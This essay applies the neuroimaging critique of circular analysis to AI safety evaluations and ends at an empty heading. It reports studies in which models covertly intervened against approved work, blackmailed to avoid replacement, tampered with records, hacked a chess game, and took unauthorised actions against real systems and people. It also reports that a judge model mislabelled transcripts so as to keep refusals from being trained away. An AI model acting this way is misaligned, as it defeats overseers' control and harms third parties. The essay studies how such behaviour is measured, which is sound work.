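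"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" examined 55 articles with 274 significant correlations. The published methods were often too brief to follow, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the researchers, and those behind 53 of the articles replied. In 28 of these articles, the researchers had computed a correlation for each voxel separately, kept the voxels in which it was high, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

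Vul and colleagues illustrated the error with a spoof investment tip. They compared temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days, kept the stocks with the strongest correlations and reported an average correlation of −0.87. Because they chose the stocks for their strong correlations, that figure gives no reason to expect the same stocks to follow the Alaskan weather the next week.

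The error can also create a false difference between groups. One of the surveyed papers reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and that activity in another area correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel for its high correlation in men and the other voxel for its high correlation in women. This inflated only the correlation for the sex used in each search, so the apparent sex difference could have come from random data. A researcher risks the same mistake by finding the prompts on which each of two models misbehaves most and then reporting that the models have different weaknesses.

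### The defence, and the answer to it

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that the critics had misdescribed the method. In their account, a whole-brain regression is a single, valid step that tests each voxel for a correlation and identifies where one reliably exists, and the correlation that researchers then report describes the result of that test and is not a second inference. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes. They estimated from Vul and colleagues' own survey that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12, which they called "a rather modest bias".

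In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected whole-brain analysis is a legitimate way to find places with a non-zero correlation. They objected mainly to the size of the reported correlations, and noted that no commentator disputed that these were inflated.

The critics disputed the claim that researchers had treated the numbers as mere description. A 2005 paper by Lieberman and two co-authors had compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that the brain measure accounted for nearly five times as much of the variation between people (74% against 16%). That conclusion depends entirely on the size of the correlation.

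The estimate of 0.12 is also weak. It is the difference between the average circular correlation and the average independent one, but the two averages come from different studies, with different effects, thresholds and amounts of noise. The independent correlations were probably inflated too, because most of the papers reporting them had found significant results in small samples, where a correlation much below 0.5 often fails to reach significance. The difference can therefore be much smaller than the inflation in either average.

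Vul and colleagues knew of only one direct measurement of the bias, by Poldrack and Mumford, who reanalysed a single data set with cross-validation. The correlation fell from about 0.81 in the circular analysis to about 0.56, and the variance explained (the square of the correlation) fell from 66% to 31%. One data set can't establish the typical size of the bias, but the bias in this one was twice the average Lieberman and colleagues had estimated.

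Both sides had a point about sample size. Lieberman and colleagues noted that Vul and colleagues' simulation, which produced a high correlation from pure noise, used only 10 people, while the surveyed studies averaged 18. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. Another commentator, Yarkoni, blamed small samples rather than circularity. But small samples also make selection bias worse, because their correlations are noisier. Selection still seems to explain most of the extreme results, because 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses.

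### What the parties agreed on in 2010

Five participants in the debate then answered the same 14 questions separately and published their answers together in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). The five included Vul and Nichols, a statistician who had criticised Vul's paper the year before, but not Lieberman.

They agreed that circular analysis was a problem in neuroscience, with slight distortions common and severe errors less so. They also agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, and that inference from a non-independent selective analysis is never acceptable. They jointly answered "No!" to the question of whether the field should discourage exploration in favour of confirmatory analysis.

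Five researchers disagreed about whether a circular estimate should ever be published. Kriegeskorte and Vul said it should not. Nichols would allow it if it was clearly labelled and the effect had been detected by a valid method. Poldrack generally wanted a non-circular estimate beside it. All five agreed that any published circular estimate needs an explicit caveat.

In the neuroimaging critique, whether data count as independent depends on the claim, a point that is especially useful for AI evaluation. New scanning runs of the same people are enough to test a claim about the people studied, but a claim about people in general requires new people. Nichols explained that a person's peculiarities appear in all of that person's scans, so dividing the scans does not produce two independent samples of the population.

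### How well the analogy fits AI evaluation

The parts of an fMRI study correspond fairly closely to the parts of an AI evaluation.

| Brain imaging | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Prompt |
| Contrast | Difference between two behaviour rates |
| Region of interest | Cluster of prompts |
| New scanning runs of the same people | Fresh runs of the same prompts |
| New people | New prompts of the same kind |

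A voxel is more like a prompt than like a transcript, because researchers can scan a voxel again and an evaluator can run a prompt again, whereas a transcript records a single event. If an algorithm has grouped transcripts into a cluster by the model's replies, the evaluator can't measure that cluster again until someone writes a rule for deciding which new transcripts belong to it.

Brain researchers can also use anatomy to define a region, such as the amygdala, without looking at any activity data. Evaluators can use prompt topics in the same way if they fix the list of topics in advance. The ROI in the second simulation had to be one connected block, which limits how closely it can follow the noise. A cluster of replies has no such limit, since the algorithm can draw its borders through hundreds of dimensions.

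An older example from psychology is in some ways closer to AI evaluation than brain imaging is. Vul and colleagues describe a 1950 experiment by Edward Cureton on how psychologists build tests from the items that best predict an outcome such as graduation. Cureton used random outcomes, chose the items that seemed to predict them, and assessed the test on the same data. The test appeared to predict well, and he concluded that the only proper interpretation of such a figure was "Baloney!" An evaluator does much the same thing by building a test suite from the prompts that produced the most anomalies and then quoting the failure rate those prompts originally produced.

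The analogy with neuroimaging fails most clearly on the time and money a second experiment takes. In the 2010 discussion, Nichols objected that life is too short and budgets too limited for double experiments, which use one group of people to locate an effect and another to measure it. Scanning new volunteers takes months, and that was the best excuse for a circular estimate. An evaluator with access to a fixed model can usually rerun the selected prompts in an afternoon, so the excuse applies only where a rerun is impossible or very expensive, for example if the developer has withdrawn the model, or if the transcript came from a user whose files and accounts the evaluator cannot recreate.

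Rerunning a model on the same prompts is like scanning the same people again, so it can't replace recruiting new subjects. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models. It collected 8,830 responses by repeating 350 prompts across eight model variants and three sets of safety instructions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

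That figure comes from the standard formula, which divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation. As m grows, the result approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which here is 350/0.171, or about 2,050. Rerunning the same 350 prompts could therefore never give the evaluators the equivalent of more than about 2,050 independent responses. They would need more prompts to learn how a model behaves on requests in general.

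Lieberman and colleagues' defence is also less useful to an AI evaluator. They could argue that a correlation's location in the brain mattered more than its size. In a report on anomalous behaviour, the rate itself is often the main finding, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if it deletes files once in 50 runs or once in 50,000. Showing only that the rate differs from zero, or from the rate for other prompts, does not help much with that decision.

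### How recent AI papers use the critique

The closest application is *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026), which cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues for the problem of finding clusters and testing the differences between them on the same data. Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, then groups the lists. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues had listed modelling the effect of selection as an option, but thought the methods had yet to be developed. The 2026 paper calculates the p-value only against data sets that would have produced the same clusters. This corrects the significance test but does not give evaluators an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs.

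Weon and Kang (2026) apply the idea more loosely in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*. They studied automatic scores that researchers validate against labels that are just as quick to produce. In their opening example, a score compares the first 50 characters of two models' replies to predict whether one model refused a request and the other did not. The label comes from searching the same 50 characters for refusal keywords. The score's agreement with this label was 0.985, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its agreement with judgements based on the complete replies was only 0.592.

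When two models were asked about stealing a car, one opened with a stock phrase about its thinking process and the other with "I cannot provide instructions". The keyword search recorded a disagreement, although both models went on to refuse. Weon and Kang caution that this example does not hold up when the labels are checked, and they rely more on a question-answering experiment in which they varied only the length of the shared text. The score's agreement with the proxy label exceeded its agreement with actual correctness by 0.184 when the shared text was 50 characters long, and by at most 0.045 when it was 120 characters or longer.

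Their remedy is to apply the keyword rule to a part of the reply that was not used to compute the score. This resembles using independent data, but the fault it addresses is not post-hoc selection, because nobody chose the cases for their results. The score and the label agree because they rely on some of the same evidence, so fresh runs would show the same agreement.

Research on the internal workings of language models is closer to the original neuroimaging setting, because researchers search a network for components that respond to something, much as neuroscientists search for voxels. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, follows the 2009 advice closely. The researchers chose the heads on one set of prompts, used another set to build the neutral activity that would replace the heads' own, and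 measured the effect of the replacement on a third. They also kept names and sentence templates separate, so that the result could not depend on wording that had influenced the choice.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), researchers chose components after looking at 25 cases, then checked that selection by measuring the same components on 55 new cases. The main effect was slightly larger in the new cases (0.057 against 0.044), but one secondary effect was no longer significant. A strong effect can survive selection almost unchanged, as the simulations in the previous section also showed, but the researchers needed the 55 new cases to know which effects were strong. They could not check their original screen of attention heads this way, because the screen was itself the selection.

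Splitting the data can also answer the narrower question of whether a selection is repeatable. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers looked for the 1% of a model's units that responded most to grammatical errors. They repeated the search on five separate sets of 200 sentence pairs and found largely the same units each time. This overlap is good evidence that the selection was not a product of noise. It does not measure how strongly the units respond, which would require choosing them on some sets and measuring their responses on another.

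*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a different warning from brain imaging to AI research. Its title refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard analyses of the time, found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that several methods for explaining neural networks give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This warning concerns false positives in the search itself, whereas Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that a measurement can be wrong even after a correct search. Both warnings suggest the same easy check. Before reporting that a cluster has an unusually high anomaly rate, an evaluator can shuffle the anomaly labels among the transcripts, repeat the whole search, and see how high a rate it finds by chance.

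## How do published AI evaluations choose the cases they report?

Selection in a brain-imaging paper happens mainly when researchers choose voxels, but in an AI evaluation the results can influence what researchers report at more stages. Evaluators make at least seven choices before publishing a rate of anomalous behaviour.

| Choice | How results can influence it |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Evaluators keep a staged situation that produced misbehaviour and drop the others |
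| Prompt wording | They rewrite the prompt until a model misbehaves |
| Model iterated against | They adjust the scenario to one model, then run other models on it |
| Transcript shown | They print the clearest run |
| Outcome category | They decide which actions count after reading some transcripts |
| Unit counted | They count actions, runs or incidents, depending on what turned up |
| Denominator | They divide by the runs of one scenario, the runs of every scenario, or all transcripts on file |

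Evaluators can prevent the results from influencing these choices by making them before the first run, for example by registering a fixed set of questions, but this isn't possible in an open-ended search.

### From a search to a count

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give enough detail to follow most of these choices. They searched for cases by imagining situations in which a failure would do harm, writing them up as simulated deployments, and running them in Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor simulates the people and environment that the tested model interacts with. They read the transcripts and turned the most compelling ones into case studies.

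They also estimated rates for three of the scenarios. They fixed each scenario, collected 20 runs per model, and used GPT-5.5 to assign each transcript to one outcome category. In the pipeline scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory disagrees with an experiment its team has approved. In the fraud scenario, a company founder wants help concealing a payment. In the disclosure scenario, an agent believes its company is misreporting a safety result.

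The pipeline scenario was run 20 times on each of 12 models, or 240 runs in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs, and 11 of those interventions were covert. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models did not intervene covertly in any of their 200 runs, though each intervened openly at least twice.

### What 20 runs can establish

Lynch and colleagues give Wilson 95% confidence intervals, which suit small samples. If x of n runs show the behaviour, p is x/n and z is 1.96, the interval is:

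(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 11 of 20, this comes to (0.646 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or 34% to 74%. For 0 of 20, it comes to (0.096 ± 0.096) ÷ 1.192, or 0% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0% to 0% for 0 of 20, which wrongly implies that 20 clean runs prove the behaviour never happens.

| Result in the pipeline scenario | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
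|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, any unauthorised intervention | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, covert only | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% |
| Kimi K2.6, covert only | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| Any one of the other ten models, covert only | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| The other ten models together, covert only | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.9% |

The 11 covert cases are good evidence that the behaviour recurs in this scenario, but its rate is still uncertain by a factor of about two. The pooled result for the ten other models limits only their average rate, so one of them could have a true rate near 16% if the other nine almost never intervened covertly.

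The error bars for this scenario in the published chart cover covert and open interventions together, so readers interested in the covert ones have to calculate that interval separately. Lynch and colleagues point out that the intervals also don't account for mistakes by the judge.

Such an interval assumes that none of the counted runs came from the search. Lynch and colleagues describe 20 runs per model of a fixed scenario, which suggests that all 20 were fresh. But they don't state whether any of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs came from the search, or whether the transcript in the case study is one of them. If one of the 11 covert cases were a search run, the rate among the rest would be 10 of 19, or 53%. If five were, the rate would fall to 6 of 15, or 40%, but the behaviour would still recur.

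### Why more runs would not remove the bias

Even if all 20 runs were fresh, they would remove only part of the selection bias. A scenario can show a high rate of anomalous behaviour in a search because of luck on a few runs, and fresh runs correct for that. It can also show a high rate because it elicits the behaviour more often than other scenarios do, and that difference will persist in fresh runs.

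Suppose an evaluator writes 100 drafts of a scenario. The model never misbehaves on 95 of them and misbehaves 60% of the time on the other five, so its average rate across the drafts is 3%. The evaluator finds one of the five and runs it 20 more times without changing the wording. The expected result is 12 of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. With 2,000 runs, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 62%, but more runs would not move it towards 3%, because they all use the same draft.

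The 60% rate is correct for that draft, but it is wrong to quote it as the model's rate in "situations like this", because the evaluator discarded 95 similar situations. The 3% isn't the rate in ordinary use either, because the evaluator wrote all the drafts to try to provoke misbehaviour.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers reported in 2025 that models in a fictional company would resort to blackmail to avoid replacement. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the lead author, described revising the scenario in response to the model's choices. If the model chose to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt that put the chief executive on a plane. They kept closing off options until the harmful one was the model's best remaining way to reach its goal, although it could still accept being replaced.

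Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs in one version. The Wilson interval is narrow, at 90% to 98%, but it applies only to the final wording. Each line was added in response to what the model had done with the previous wording, and the interval doesn't account for that.

A known scenario can also give a rate that is too low. After Anthropic changed its training, several later Claude models scored zero on the original blackmail test. According to Exame, the company cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results, and that the improvement did not guarantee similar behaviour in different situations.

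### Why the rates do not rank the models

Lynch and colleagues warn readers not to rank models by their rates, partly because the number of runs is small. They describe Grok 4.3's intervention rate of 3 in 20 as the lowest in the pipeline scenario, but they also report a rate of 2 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7. The error hardly matters, because the intervals overlap widely, at 5% to 36% for Grok and 3% to 30% for Claude.

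The more serious reason is that they developed each scenario against particular models. To extend the invented example, suppose a second model also misbehaves 60% of the time on five of the 100 drafts, but on a different five. Across all 100 drafts, the two models are equally prone to misbehave. The evaluator searches with the first model, picks one of the five drafts on which it misbehaves, and runs each model on that draft 20 times. The first model is expected to misbehave in 12 runs and the second in none. An exact test on that result gives a p-value of about 0.00005, so the models do differ on this draft. If the evaluator had searched with the second model, the result would have been reversed.

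For the 12 models that appear in all three scenarios, a model's count in one scenario does little to predict its count in another. Each count is out of 20 runs.

| Model | Pipeline: any unauthorised intervention | Fraud: tampering with records | Disclosure: sending confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
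| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Grok 4.3 looks like one of the safest models in the pipeline scenario and one of the worst in the fraud scenario. This difference need not be an effect of selection, since a model fails the fraud scenario by going along with its user and the pipeline scenario by acting against its team. But a reader who saw the results of only one scenario would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

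There is no simple way to correct for the choice of search model. Lynch and colleagues iterated on the pipeline scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini had the highest rate of any model, while Opus had no covert cases. They also did much of their work on the fraud scenario against Opus 4.5, which tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs. Since a model can have a low rate on a scenario that researchers developed against it, subtracting a fixed amount from every search model's rate would be wrong for some of them.

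The disclosure scenario has several of these problems. Its case study features Opus 4.5, which then scored 0 in 20. Lynch and colleagues partly explain the discrepancy. They had revised the scenario, and Opus 4.5 had produced higher rates in earlier versions, where a human character played a more active part. They also counted a different behaviour. In the case study, the model encouraged an employee to disclose information, but they had no reliable automated judge for that pattern, so they counted only runs in which the model itself sent information outside the company. The 0 in 20 is therefore not the rate of the behaviour in the case study.

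### What counts as a case

The rate reported for the 240 pipeline runs depends heavily on which interventions are counted. It is 42% (100 of 240) if all unauthorised interventions are included, but 5% (12 of 240) if only covert ones are.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 95% or 55%, depending on the same choice. In 12 of its 20 runs, the model remarked that the scenario might be an evaluation, and 7 of the 11 covert cases came from those runs. A stricter category that excluded those 7 cases as possible reactions to a test would lower the rate to 20%, or 4 of 20 runs. For their main case study, Lynch and colleagues chose a transcript without any such remark, which makes it more persuasive as a warning about real deployments but less typical of the covert runs. They publish the counts for each category, so readers can choose the category that fits their question.

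Evaluators also choose which judge scores the outputs and what cut-off to use. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, scored the same set of model outputs with different judges and cut-offs. The share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. An evaluator who tried several of these settings and kept the most striking result would be selecting cases, just as if they had tried several prompts and kept the most striking result.

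*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes a sabotage evaluation of four Claude models. Human reviewers checked every case of unprompted sabotage that the judge had flagged and found only false positives, so the rate fell to zero.

Lynch and colleagues also found that a judge's labels can depend on what the judge is told about how they will be used. They asked various models to label whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied with an instruction in 18 transcripts where it had refused. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said this about the "compliant" label instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

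The 18 transcripts concerned subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so they were not a neutral sample. Lynch and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the 85.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.1%. The drop from 85.6% to 16.7% is much safer evidence because the transcripts were the same under both prompts, though its size could differ for other transcripts.

### Actions, runs and incidents

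*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much a reported rate can depend on the unit counted. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. After a security alert, its staff reviewed every run and catalogued 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

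| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models | 2 of 7 | 29% |

The count of 19 actions is the largest figure and the least suitable for calculating a rate. AISI explains that the actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If the staff had divided that activity into finer steps, the count would have been higher even though the agent's behaviour was the same. The number of affected runs depends less on how staff divide the activity, because a run either contains such an action or does not.

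Even the runs were not fully independent, because they shared the open internet and later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left there. The Wilson interval for 9 of 43 is 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs, so it is probably too narrow.

The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs it misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task was impossible within its intended scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

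The table also can't show that the evaluation itself was selected. The 8.2% covers all the runs of this evaluation, but the evaluation drew attention because something had gone wrong in it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the rate across all of them would probably be lower. The same bias inflates a prompt's rate when an evaluator mentions the prompt only after an anomaly.

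The choice of tasks can change a rate just as much. *Gram* (2026), an auditing framework published by Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 95% of runs in the pipeline scenario. The two figures may involve different models, and they rest on different definitions and judges. Even without those differences, they needn't conflict, because a low average can include a scenario with a high rate. If all the misbehaviour in *Gram* had occurred in one of 17 equally sampled scenarios, the rate in that scenario would have been between 34% and 51%. Nor can readers infer the rates in the other 16 scenarios from a high rate in one.

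A reported rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which the model might have had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe. The first search gives a rate of about one in 47,000 transcripts, and the second gives about one in 120 million.

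The second figure makes incidents look over 2,000 times rarer, but both figures describe the same model behaviour. Anthropic widened the search to find missed incidents, so it made sense to include transcripts where an incident was unlikely. However, those transcripts are of little use in a denominator. The relevant population for a rate is the runs in which the model had internet access by mistake and could have reached an outside system.

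Even a small experiment may have more than one reasonable denominator. When Lynch and colleagues gave their judges a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7% of calls. But the model now returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. Of the roughly 22 valid labels left, 6 (27%) were wrong. The 6.7% rate is the right one for estimating how often a call produces a wrong label, but a reader deciding how far to trust the valid labels needs the 27% rate.

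### The criticism of anecdotal evidence

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) more broadly criticised research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The ape researchers chose such examples from a huge number of observations, and had no estimate of how often an apt combination would occur by chance.

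The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it, the opposite of what he had hoped to find. He discovered this only because he analysed all of the exchanges, including the dull ones.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the literature on scheming relies on anecdote in the same way. Many papers do report how often a behaviour occurred, but much of the discussion concerns a few compelling examples. They also object to elaborate scenarios that leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, because such scenarios provide little evidence of how common the behaviour would be elsewhere. They recommend that researchers who publish an example also report how often they saw the behaviour and in what circumstances.

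Summerfield and colleagues found problems with some of the counts too. One study of models playing chess against a strong program reported how often each model hacked the game. It counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could simply be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

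Even a well-behaved model can have a rate above zero. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and then tested it for broad misalignment. The judge marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. An evaluator who found a rate of 6% after training a model on harmful material could therefore not attribute all of it to the harmful content.

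Gupta and colleagues want researchers to say which kind of claim they are making. A behavioural claim has the form "in setting S, with evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p". Claims about effects in the world, or about why the model acts as it does, need further evidence. Gupta and colleagues also ask researchers to label exploratory work as such, and to prefer the full distribution of outcomes to selected examples.

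*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* meets many of these demands. It gives the counts beside the case studies, names the models that its researchers iterated against, and publishes all the counted transcripts. But it doesn't report how many scenarios led nowhere. Lynch and colleagues mention other scenarios they tried but give no total, so a reader can't even judge whether the pipeline scenario was one success in five attempts or one in 500.

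### The existence-proof reply

Researchers who build such scenarios answer that they never meant to measure a rate. Lynch told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks, and that a deliberately shocking demonstration was the best way to do it. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, wrote that they had always stated prominently that the result came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. An earlier study of deceptive behaviour, quoted by Summerfield and colleagues, presents its single example as "an existence proof" rather than as evidence of likelihood.

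One sound transcript is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, however long the search for it took. To judge whether the transcript is sound, readers need a complete account of the set-up more than the number of attempts. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a well-known claim that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him about being a robot. Accounts of the episode often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser on the model's behalf. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher contributed. The episode may still show that the model could produce a deceptive message, but not that it could plan and carry out the whole scheme.

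Showing that a model can behave a certain way is more interesting when evaluators did less to elicit the behaviour. Almost any model will write a threat if the prompt asks for one. The AISI incident is a stronger existence proof than most because nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone and their actions reached real people. The permissive conditions limit what the incident implies about released products, but it still shows that these models could act this way in that setup.

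Summerfield and colleagues object that a single case might be a fluke. They compare it to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out, because nobody can tell from one call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. This objection doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the pipeline scenario, where 11 covert cases in 20 repeated runs are too many to be a fluke. So a chosen case followed by fresh runs can support the claims that a behaviour is possible and that it recurs in the chosen scenario.

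An existence proof gives researchers a reason to investigate a behaviour, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere, what causes it, or which model is worse. It also cannot support claims of absence, because the ten models with no covert case in the pipeline scenario might have one in a scenario that the researchers developed against them. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that finding a prompt that works is not enough, and that safety research should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why it happens.

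Readers can easily mistake evidence that a behaviour is possible for evidence that it is likely. Transformer found that most press coverage of the blackmail study did not make clear that the researchers had set out to elicit blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Hubinger argued that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results. That is fair where the caveats are prominent, but people repeat a figure such as 96% more often than the caveat beside it.

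Some researchers would accept weaker evidence because the potential harm is so great. Gupta and colleagues agree that a behavioural finding can be enough to justify monitoring, further investigation or disclosure by the developer, even without a reliable rate. They object to describing the finding as more certain than it is. A developer can decide to watch for covert interventions because of one transcript, but needs a rate from a relevant population to estimate how many to expect.

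## Which held-out designs give an unbiased rate?

An estimated rate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the study would equal the true rate in some population. Held-out data can provide such an estimate, but different ways of obtaining the data give estimates for different populations.

| Held-out data | What the evaluator does | Rate it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the existing transcripts | Sets some aside before the search and measures the pattern on them | The rate for the prompts and conditions that produced the transcripts |
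| Fresh runs of the selected prompts | Runs the flagged prompts again | The average rate of those exact prompts |
| Fresh prompts from the same source | Draws new prompts from the same log, generator or question bank | The source's average rate, or the rate for those of its prompts that fit the pattern |
| A new scenario family | Asks people who have not seen the results to write new situations | The average rate across situations that such writers produce |

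None of these is the rate in ordinary use, unless the prompts are a fair sample of ordinary use.

### Rerunning the flagged prompts

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a true anomaly rate of 2%, about 16 prompts showed at least two anomalies in 10 runs. If the evaluator runs each of the 16 another 100 times, the 1,600 runs should produce about 32 anomalies, or 2%. The 95% interval for that result is 1.4% to 2.8%.

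This estimate is unbiased because the choice of prompts depended only on the first runs. Call the true rates of the 16 prompts q₁ to q₁₆. Even if some prompts were chosen because of chance results in the first runs, the expected number of anomalies in the new runs is 100 × (q₁ + … + q₁₆), and dividing by 1,600 gives the prompts' average true rate. The new runs must use the same model as the first, and the first runs must not affect the new ones, which could happen if an agent left files where later agents could find them.

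In this example, the 2% is also the rate for all 1,000 prompts, but only because the prompts are identical. In the version with 50 bad prompts, fresh runs of the 35 or so flagged prompts would give about 18%, compared with about 2% for the whole set.

### Splitting what already exists

If new runs are impossible, for instance because the transcripts came from real users, the evaluator can set some of the transcripts aside, as long as this happens before anyone starts searching.

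Suppose the evaluator searches only the first five runs of each of the 1,000 identical prompts. About 96 prompts will show at least one anomaly, and their 480 remaining runs should produce about 10 anomalies, a rate of 2%. However, searching fewer runs weakens the search. If the evaluator requires two anomalies, only about four prompts pass, and there is a 68% chance that their 19 or so remaining runs contain no anomalies.

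In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used two kinds of split to correct for selection in a much larger search. Robbani tested whether a language model's internal representation of demographic groups matches how those groups differ in real opinion surveys. The search covered 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, a small open model, including 1,024 attention heads, to find the closest match. The measure was a correlation rather than a rate, but the highest of 1,024 correlations is inflated in the same way as the highest of 1,000 rates.

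Each group combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, and Robbani described it to the model in four wordings. For the held-out wording test, Robbani chose the best head using three wordings and scored it on the fourth, holding out each wording in turn. For the split-half test, Robbani chose the best head using half the groups, scored it on the other half, and took the median score over 200 random splits.

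| Attributes | Best head, selected and scored on all the data | Held-out range from the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

Testing on a held-out wording shows whether the match holds for the same groups when the phrasing changes, while testing on a held-out half shows whether it extends to other groups.

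Repeated splitting also changes what the number measures, because each split can choose a different head. For religion and party, one head came first in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, no head came first in more than 22, so the split-half figure there measures how well the search does on average, not how well any particular head does. An evaluator who repeatedly splits transcripts and averages the results likewise gets the rate for whatever the search tends to flag, which may differ from the rate for the final list of flagged prompts.

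Robbani then fixed one head, L11 H16, and found a significant match in all six pairs of attributes. But Robbani acknowledges first noticing this head because it kept appearing in the top-10 lists from the same data. A second model family also had a head of this kind, in a different place. This is good support for the general finding, but it can't confirm L11 H16's score.

### New questions and new scenarios

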